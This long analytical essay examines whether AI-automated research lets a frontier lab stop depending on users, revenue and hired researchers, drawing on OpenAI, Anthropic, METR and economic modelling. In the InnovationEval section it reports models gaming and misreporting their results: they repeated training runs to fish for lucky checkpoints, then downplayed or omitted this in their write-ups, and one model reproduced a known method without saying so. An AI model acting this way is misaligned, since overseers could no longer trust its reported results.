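# Automated AI research inside a lab: whether the leader still needs users, revenue and hired researchers

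## What a frontier AI lab gets from users, revenue and hired researchers

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Most of it happens inside frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the best existing level. So far, these labs have depended heavily on outsiders. Users supply data, customers and investors pay for the computers, and researchers want to work where the best models are. Once AI systems do most of the research, that dependence might weaken, and a leading lab might extend its lead even without outside support, or it might come to depend on whoever owns its chips instead.

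### How a lab makes a better model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable values. In pre-training, the lab feeds it an enormous amount of text and adjusts the values until the model predicts that text well. The lab then trains the model further on narrower material, including sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to pass a test. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which changes are worth including in the next large training run.

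*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition among AI companies, lists compute, data and talent as the three main inputs. Compute, the largest cost, means chips and time on them for training models, running experiments and running finished models. By 2024 the developers of leading models had increased their training compute about fourfold a year for 15 years, and their spending on it about threefold a year. They did so partly because researchers had found scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more training compute and so make very large purchases less risky.

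The lab's researchers supply research labour, which is the thinking and coding work of AI research. The term is slightly broader than "talent" because it includes the part of this work that AI systems can now do.

A lab can to some extent substitute one input for another. Good engineers raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, so a lab with better engineers can manage with fewer chips. A lab that runs short of human text can also have its models generate synthetic text or practise against themselves, which Korinek and Vipra describe as in effect replacing data with compute.

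### Three flywheels

A flywheel is a loop in which success brings users, money or staff, which bring more success. Labs use the word themselves. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), describes one in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, in which compute supports research, research leads to better products, products bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute.

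One loop depends on user data. An introduction in the Network Law Review to work by Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland says that more users allow better training, which attracts more users. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports more than one billion active users and more than two million business customers. But the benefit it describes is mostly learning where customers find value and where they run into trouble, which is closer to product research than to raw training material. Korinek and Vipra accept that the loop exists but add that user data is not the main source of gains in model quality. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of each further batch of data falls steeply enough. Of the three loops, this one looks the weakest, even before any automation.

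The loop from revenue to compute is much better documented. Friar puts OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue went from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She thinks OpenAI would have gained customers faster with more compute. The parallel growth doesn't show how much of the compute was paid for by revenue, and OpenAI also lists private capital and commercial partnerships as sources of money for growth. But compute commitments are now so large that it is hard to see how a lab could meet them without customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, counts $141 billion raised against roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

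A lab's reputation also attracts good researchers, who in turn add to its reputation. Researchers prefer employers with enough compute for work on the best models, and Korinek and Vipra report that labs use access to compute as a recruiting tool. Good researchers also want to work with other good researchers. A new entrant therefore has to pay more to hire people away from the leaders, and because the expertise takes years to acquire, higher salaries do little to increase the supply in the short run. Much of a leading lab's advantage in hiring depends on its compute, and a well-known lab with few chips would presumably find it harder to recruit.

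Korinek and Vipra describe a fourth loop, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. Models have become useful for programming and other research work, so a lab with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on the next version, which will help with the version after that. This loop raises doubts about the other three because it doesn't involve users, customers or job applicants.

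### The decoupling argument

Decoupling is a fall in how much an extra unit of outside data, revenue or hired talent adds to a lab's rate of progress. It is a matter of degree: a lab can be largely decoupled and still have customers. Written out as premises, the argument that automation brings decoupling runs like this:

1. AI systems come to do most of the research labour in a frontier lab, so one more hired researcher adds little.
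2. The added research labour makes the lab's models improve faster, even if its compute grows no faster than before.
3. The lab can get the training data it needs without outside users.
4. The lab gains more from using its best model on its own research than from releasing it.
5. The lab can pay for its compute without selling access to its best model.

If all five premises hold, progress depends mainly on compute and on the quality of the lab's own models. The premises are fairly independent, so someone could accept the first and reject any of the others. There is at least some sign that the first is starting to hold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

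The argument about incentives, which mainly supports premise 4, comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A wider definition is more useful for this question, one that covers any use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. Under this definition, a lab that sells a model and also uses it to develop the next one is deploying it internally.

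Stix and colleagues note that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a lab has. A lab that automated their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They write that revenue from selling access to models "may quickly pale" next to what that could bring. Competition also discourages release, since every release gives rivals a capable tool and some information about how far the leader has got. They therefore expect that labs may gradually reduce outside release, perhaps until the most advanced systems are used only inside the company.

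This is a plausible account of motives, but it has two gaps. First, whether the labour of tens of millions of automated researchers would produce anything like a matching amount of progress depends on premise 2, which the incentives argument largely assumes. Second, Stix and colleagues borrow the phrase "winner takes all" from the International AI Safety Report, which explains that training a model is expensive but serving each further user is cheap, so a leader can capture a large market quickly. This only works if the company sells access to its model, so a lab that keeps its best model to itself gives up that advantage and has to rely on the intelligence feedback loop instead.

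Besides bringing in sales, staying in public view with a popular product helps a lab attract job applicants and reassure investors. If AI systems take over most research tasks, the lab will need applicants less, but it will need investors as much as before unless a government or some other patron funds it. Of the lab's outside dependencies, the need to raise money is probably the hardest to end.

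### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives an AI lab's view of the subject and outlines three possible futures.

In one of the three futures Anthropic's essay describes, the trend stalls. More training might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or the world might run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic considers this unlikely. In the second, AI systems do a large part of the development work while people still set directions and judge results, and Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic writes that the pace of progress is then "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or by how fast the systems discover more efficient ways to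 train and run models.

The middle scenario is awkward for premise 1. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If AI systems do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose AI systems do nine-tenths of the work at ten times the speed. The lab then moves about 5.3 times faster, and however fast the AI systems get, it never moves more than ten times faster. At that limit, halving the time people spend on their remaining tenth would double the speed of the entire lab. So AI systems could do most of the research while the few people who choose problems and check results become more valuable than ever. Anthropic reports an early case of this: after AI systems had sped up the writing of code,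 human review of that code became a bottleneck. Decoupling from hired talent seems to require that AI systems do nearly all of the work, judgement included, or at least that the lab already employs all the judgement it can use.

Full self-improvement avoids this problem but runs into another. If compute sets the pace, users' data and new recruits may well stop mattering much, but money matters more because it buys compute. Revenue loses its importance only if premise 5 is true and somebody other than customers pays. This seems a serious complication for arguments that a lab can do without the outside world.

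According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company's core business plan is to close the loop of AI self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that a lab no longer needs customers has mild and extreme versions, and evidence for a mild version gives little support to an extreme one.

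The mildest version is that a lab delays releasing its best model, which clearly happens. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public did. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the model Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark as an example of labs "living in the future". Sottiaux had a product to promote, so the figure deserves some caution. A lab may also delay a release for reasons other than advantage. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and held it back until early 2024, which Stix and colleagues attribute to caution about safety.

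In a stronger version of this plan, the lab keeps its best model internal indefinitely and lives off sales of older ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found staff at both companies worried that their strongest models are too dangerous to release. According to a summary of her report by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, one option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The motive would be safety, but the lab would still rely on sales of older models. Whether that business would survive depends on the competition. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original version, by Korinek and Vipra's count. An old model can lose its market in well under two years if rivals keep releasing new ones. The plan is less risky commercially if the lab has a very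 long lead or if its rivals also hold back their best models.

In the extreme case, a lab sells nothing until it has reached its goal. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues infer that every system the company builds before then will very likely stay inside the company.

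A lab can delay a release for a few months if premise 4 holds for those months. Selling only older models relies more on premise 5, though the lab still collects revenue and some user data. Selling nothing requires premises 3 and 5 to hold in full for as long as the work takes.

### An entrenched leader or a stronger landlord

People draw two conclusions from decoupling. One is that the leader becomes entrenched, with a lead that rivals cannot close by ordinary effort and spending. Korinek and Vipra say the intelligence feedback loop may let the leading lab pull further and further ahead, provided that further progress does not get harder too fast. Their own market history gives some reason for doubt. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they take as a sign of how open the field was to anyone willing to spend enough. That was in 2024, though,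 when AI systems did far less of the research.

The other conclusion is that power moves to compute owners, the companies or states that own the chips and data centres others rent. If every serious lab can run as many automated researchers as its chips allow, labs will compete for chips. Korinek and Vipra saw this kind of leverage in Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, at a time when Microsoft was also developing competing models. OpenAI has since spread its business over several providers, and Friar describes its policy as "partnering rather than owning". Having more providers strengthens OpenAI's bargaining position, but it still relies on compute that others own.

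Both conclusions can be true at once when the leader owns its compute. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its frontier models on them, so if Google led the field, the entrenched leader and the powerful compute owner would be the same company. But if the leader rents its compute, its models might stay ahead for years while its suppliers raise their prices or give their own labs first access to new chips.

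## OpenAI and Anthropic: how much research work AI now does

The first premise of the decoupling argument combines two claims, that AI systems come to do most of a lab's research labour and that hiring one more researcher then adds little. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the few people who do the remaining work may become more valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their own automation in 2026, which can be used to check how far each claim holds. Most of these measurements count activity, such as hours, code and spending, but the premise is about progress, which is much harder to measure.

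### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running programs and checking the results. It can start other agents to handle parts of the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the research staff's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the humans worked.

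The figure measures how long agents run, so it doesn't mean that they do three-quarters of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, including agents running in parallel and the helpers they start. This could overstate useful work, because six hours spent on a hopeless approach count as six hours, or understate it, because a day's work done in ten minutes counts as only ten minutes.

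OpenAI also priced its researchers' agent use at API rates, which are what outside developers pay. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use in November at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so a $7,000-a-day user may not be a scientist testing ideas.

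The kind of work the agents do in this time matters more than the total. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August the shares of coding, technical help and monitoring of training runs had all grown, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A program takes thousands of tokens and a decision to drop a project takes a handful, so planning would look small even if agents did a lot of it. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

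### Which tasks agents can finish

A better measure is how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents now finish 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. In March, they finished 23% without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also highlights the 46% figure.

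The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably keep back those they expect an agent to botch, so the figure is probably higher than the rate for all tasks of that length. But as researchers come to trust their agents more, they will delegate harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. According to OpenAI's September post, an AI classifier judged from the sessions whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. If the November figure rests on the same method, it covers mainly tasks with a clear right answer, and much research has no such answer.

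Longer tasks still need people. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September post involved at least one human intervention. The agents' abilities are also uneven within engineering. Udinmwen reports that in November they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). This is a little surprising, since coding is supposed to be what agents do best, and it suggests that the claim "AI writes the code" holds for some kinds of code much more than for others.

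The clearest sign of replacement at OpenAI, though a modest one, is a decline in researchers' use of human technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Agents seem to have taken over this specific job, which skilled people did a year earlier.

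### Code volume and staff surveys at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an October 2026 report on Anthropic's share filing, the news site Infobae said that Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

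If the two multiples are comparable, engineers' output of code grew more than fivefold within a few months. Their usefulness very likely grew less. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Models may write longer programs than people do for the same function, and when code takes little effort to write, people also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would never have spent that long on them.

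Staff surveys are an attempt to measure output directly. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. A month earlier, the median answer for the previous model had been two times, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post on Benjamin Todd's newsletter. The post also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks the true gain with Mythos Preview was around 1.6 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for not publishing the wording of the question or how long people spent answering it.

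There are good reasons to side with the sceptics on the size of the number. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap is partly because people do more low-value tasks once these become quick. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they were about 20% slower with it. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at estimating their speed. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds and found it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

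### From code to research speed

Even a perfectly measured gain in coding would not carry over to research one for one. Amdahl's law gives a sense of how much gets lost. Suppose a researcher spends half the working day on code and half on reading, thinking, talking to colleagues and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, research speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8.

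If coding becomes 45 times faster, the researcher becomes about 1.96 times faster overall, and with instant coding the figure would be exactly 2. Raising the coding speedup from 8 to 45 times therefore makes the researcher only about 10% faster overall.

The calculation assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of coding and thinking. In practice, coding can replace some of the thinking, since a researcher who can get code easily can test five variants instead of working out which one is best. If code and everything else contribute equally and can partly replace each other in this way, output might grow with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code would then yield about 2.8 times the research, which is well above the 1.8 times calculated for a fixed mix but still much less than eight.

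The bottleneck in research also shifts as AI does more of the work. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. At Anthropic, code review became a bottleneck, and Claude now reads every proposed change before it is merged. The company found in a retrospective check that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Review is therefore getting faster too, but staff now have far more ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

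### Research taste

Researchers call this ability to choose "research taste", which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic considers it the main area where people still have an advantage, and a lot depends on whether that advantage lasts.

People no longer have an advantage over AI on research tasks where somebody else has set the goal and the scoring. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them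 as speedups of real training. The comparisons between models and with the human are more informative.

Agents have also done well with somewhat more freedom. Anthropic gave a group of them the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

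Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly using records of real work sessions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time by April 2026.

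The selection obviously favours the models, since the human had made a poor choice in every case. So Anthropic also checked 127 moments at which the human's next step had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. The two results allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a lab let the model overrule the researcher at every step. With a 64% win rate where the researcher chose poorly and 20% where the researcher chose well, the model would win more than half the time only if the researcher chose poorly at more than about two-thirds of all steps. Presumably no competent researcher is wrong that often. A model of this quality would be quite useful for raising doubts about a plan, but a lab would do worse if it let the model make the decisions.

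Anthropic has nonetheless started to let Claude lead some work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to take over than the first quarter was. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the lab would move only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

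Anthropic argues that it would matter less than people think if AI systems never acquired good research taste. Breakthrough ideas come years apart, it says, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. People who spend all their time setting directions could also each direct far more work than before. This argument has some merit, but one of Anthropic's own models is a counterexample. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview's jump in capability equalled more than eight months of progress in two. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. It has kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this. If it is right, a few people's ideas produced months' worth of ordinary progress as recently as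 that model, and a lab that failed to hire or keep those people would have lost a great deal of progress.

### InnovationEval, a test of invention

AI labs have a stake in what they report about automation, so an outside test carries extra weight. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one that people recently published. The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on an AI chip) and a strong existing method to beat.

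Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and removed gains Sol had got by illegitimate means, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models also misreported their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that used such agents for open-ended research would need every result checked by people skilled enough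 to spot a plausible but empty finding.

The test also suggests that supplying agents with ideas may not be enough, because they had trouble with execution as well as invention. Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the top score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when given the paper's text.

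InnovationEval has so far used only one technique, so it is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse, and the labs may have better models internally. Agents did better in Anthropic's safety project, where they closed 97% of the gap, probably in part because improving on a weak supervisor working alone is easier than beating a strong published method.

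### METR's estimate of overall speed

Premise 1 depends on whether the lab as a whole moves faster. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

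The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. That fits with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

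The doubling is provisional for several reasons. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, and AI systems are best suited to such tasks. Epoch AI's public version of the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when models that were not yet public are added. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors, so readers cannot check part of METR's conclusion.

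METR's report is nevertheless hard to dismiss. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, who was sceptical of the staff survey, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. It wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

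A doubled pace is compatible with the poor results in InnovationEval, because agents can speed up a lab by saving time for the people who invent things, even if the agents invent nothing themselves.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive AI would have to make research labour to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows as before and normally supplies between a third and a half of the improvement, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Improving algorithms takes both research labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which is open to dispute, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To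 allow for uncertainty about the first step, she uses a range of 2 to 3 and squares it, so AI would have to make research labour 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to perhaps 10 times today because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times.

The conclusion is very sensitive to the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give algorithms that improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and labour that is only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The tenfold figure is also demanding because, by Amdahl's law, researchers can't become ten times faster unless AI greatly speeds up at least nine-tenths of their previous work. The lower range seems easier to reconcile with agents that often need help on half-day tasks. But the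 tenfold figure is not absurd, since OpenAI's agents differ from Anthropic's.

### Which researchers the labs still need

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth much more than ten times the staff, since large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up as much as better models have. This already supports premise 1 to some extent.

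One more researcher may still add a lot, because a new hire gets the same agents as everyone else, and someone who picks good problems can now get many more of them solved. Whether that person adds more or less than a hire did in 2024 depends on whether the lab lacks good research directions or the chips to test them. If it lacks chips, a new researcher mostly competes with colleagues for the chips to run experiments.

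The limited public evidence on hiring and pay doesn't suggest that the labs have stopped needing people. In Cotra's model, Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate. Spending on agents is an indirect guide to how much the labs value a researcher's time. At list prices, $600 a day comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. OpenAI's decision to put that much computing behind individual staff looks more like a bet that a capable person with many agents is worth the expense than an attempt to replace researchers with something cheaper. However, high spending could reflect either a gifted scientist or someone who lets agents run all night, and it isn't evidence that salaries have risen.

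AI is mostly replacing work that comes with instructions, such as writing routine research code, monitoring training runs, helping with broken experiments and tuning a program towards a fixed score. People who mainly did this work are now much easier to replace, and presumably so are junior researchers who carried out other people's experiments. Engineers who can write difficult inference code are still hard to replace. So are researchers who can tell a real result from a lucky one, a skill that is needed more as agents produce more results, some of them misleading. The case that labs still depend on hired talent is strongest for the few people who come up with advances like those behind Mythos Preview.

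This probably means that a leading lab will hire fewer people to run experiments and compete harder for people with proven judgement. Researchers have usually acquired that judgement by running experiments for others. A lab that stops hiring beginners therefore saves money now but may later have to pay to hire experienced researchers away from its rivals, unless its models learn to judge research before such people become scarce.

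## Whitfill and Wu's estimates: whether compute becomes the limit

The second premise of the decoupling argument is that extra research labour makes a lab's models improve faster even if its compute grows no faster than before. This isn't obvious, because experiments need chips. A lab could add a million automated researchers and still be able to run only the same number of experiments.

How much a shortage of compute would limit automated research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for frontier labs and got two conflicting results from the same data. One estimate implies that labour replaces compute easily, and the other implies that it can't replace compute at all.

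### A formula for research output

Most of this debate uses a standard production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output:

F = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*F* is research output, the amount of useful research a lab does in a given period. *L* is research labour, by people or AI systems, and *K* is experiment compute, the chips and time available for testing ideas. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. ρ (rho) controls how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

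The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, meaning that each is of limited use without the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a). With equal weights, this gives the square-root rule that Cotra used to estimate how productive Anthropic's research labour had become.

Suppose the weights are equal (*a* = 0.5) and a lab starts with one unit of each input, so *F* is 1. AI then raises *L* to 100 while *K* stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or 30.25. The table also shows what happens if the lab then doubles one of its inputs.

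| σ | Output at L = 100, K = 1 | After doubling K | After doubling L instead | Ceiling as L grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.33 | 8.93 | 6.23 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 | none |
| 2 | 30.25 | 32.6 | 57.3 | none |

At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the AI workforce doesn't quite double research output, and the lab should spend its next dollar on chips for experiments. At σ = 2, after the same increase, doubling those chips raises output by only 8%, while doubling the AI workforce again raises it by almost 90%.

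### AI workers are a use of compute

The example leaves out that AI workers need chips too. Whitfill and Wu write research labour as

L = H + A·I/c

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the quality of the lab's algorithms, *I* is inference compute (the chips that run finished models) and *c* is the compute it takes to run one AI researcher. The second term is the number of AI researchers the lab can run at once. The lab can double it by doubling the chips or by finding algorithms that need half as many.

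This treats a better model as more copies of the same worker. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that formulas like this imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. So "model quality" in the formula has to stand for both cheaper workers and workers who can do things that no number of weaker ones could.

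Once AI workers greatly outnumber people, *H* hardly affects the total. The lab then uses its stock of chips for both labour and experiments, and the quality of its models determines how much labour each chip supplies. Compute and model quality are therefore the two main inputs, as in the decoupling argument.

In this formula, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is. So a heavily automated lab that doubles all its research chips gets twice the research output, even if σ is 2 and compute looks unimportant in the table. The value of σ determines how far the lab can get by improving its models without adding chips.

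Suppose a lab divides its research chips evenly between experiments and AI workers, and better models make each worker's chip 100 times as productive. At σ = 2, the lab does best by giving 99% of its chips to AI workers, and its research output rises about 50-fold. At σ = 0.5, it does best by giving 91% of its chips to experiments, because it already has more ideas than it can test. Output then rises only 3.3 times, and it would rise at most fourfold even if AI workers needed no chips.

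### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu were interested in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any extra chips. They assume that algorithm quality *A* improves at the rate

θ·A^φ·F^λ

where θ is a constant and λ, at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the next step. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be more than 1, which they consider possible on existing evidence. If σ is below 1, research output runs into a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find this fairly implausible, since it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

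The second premise requires much less than an explosion. At σ = 0.8, a lab with a hundred times the labour and the same compute does more than five times the research, which would be an enormous advantage even if it never grew.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how labs respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that keeps its costs down buys more chips per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

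ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Here *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and labs respond by doubling their compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they quadruple it, σ is 2.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Many of the figures are guesswork. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute, the ratio a press report had given for OpenAI in 2024, at every lab in every year.

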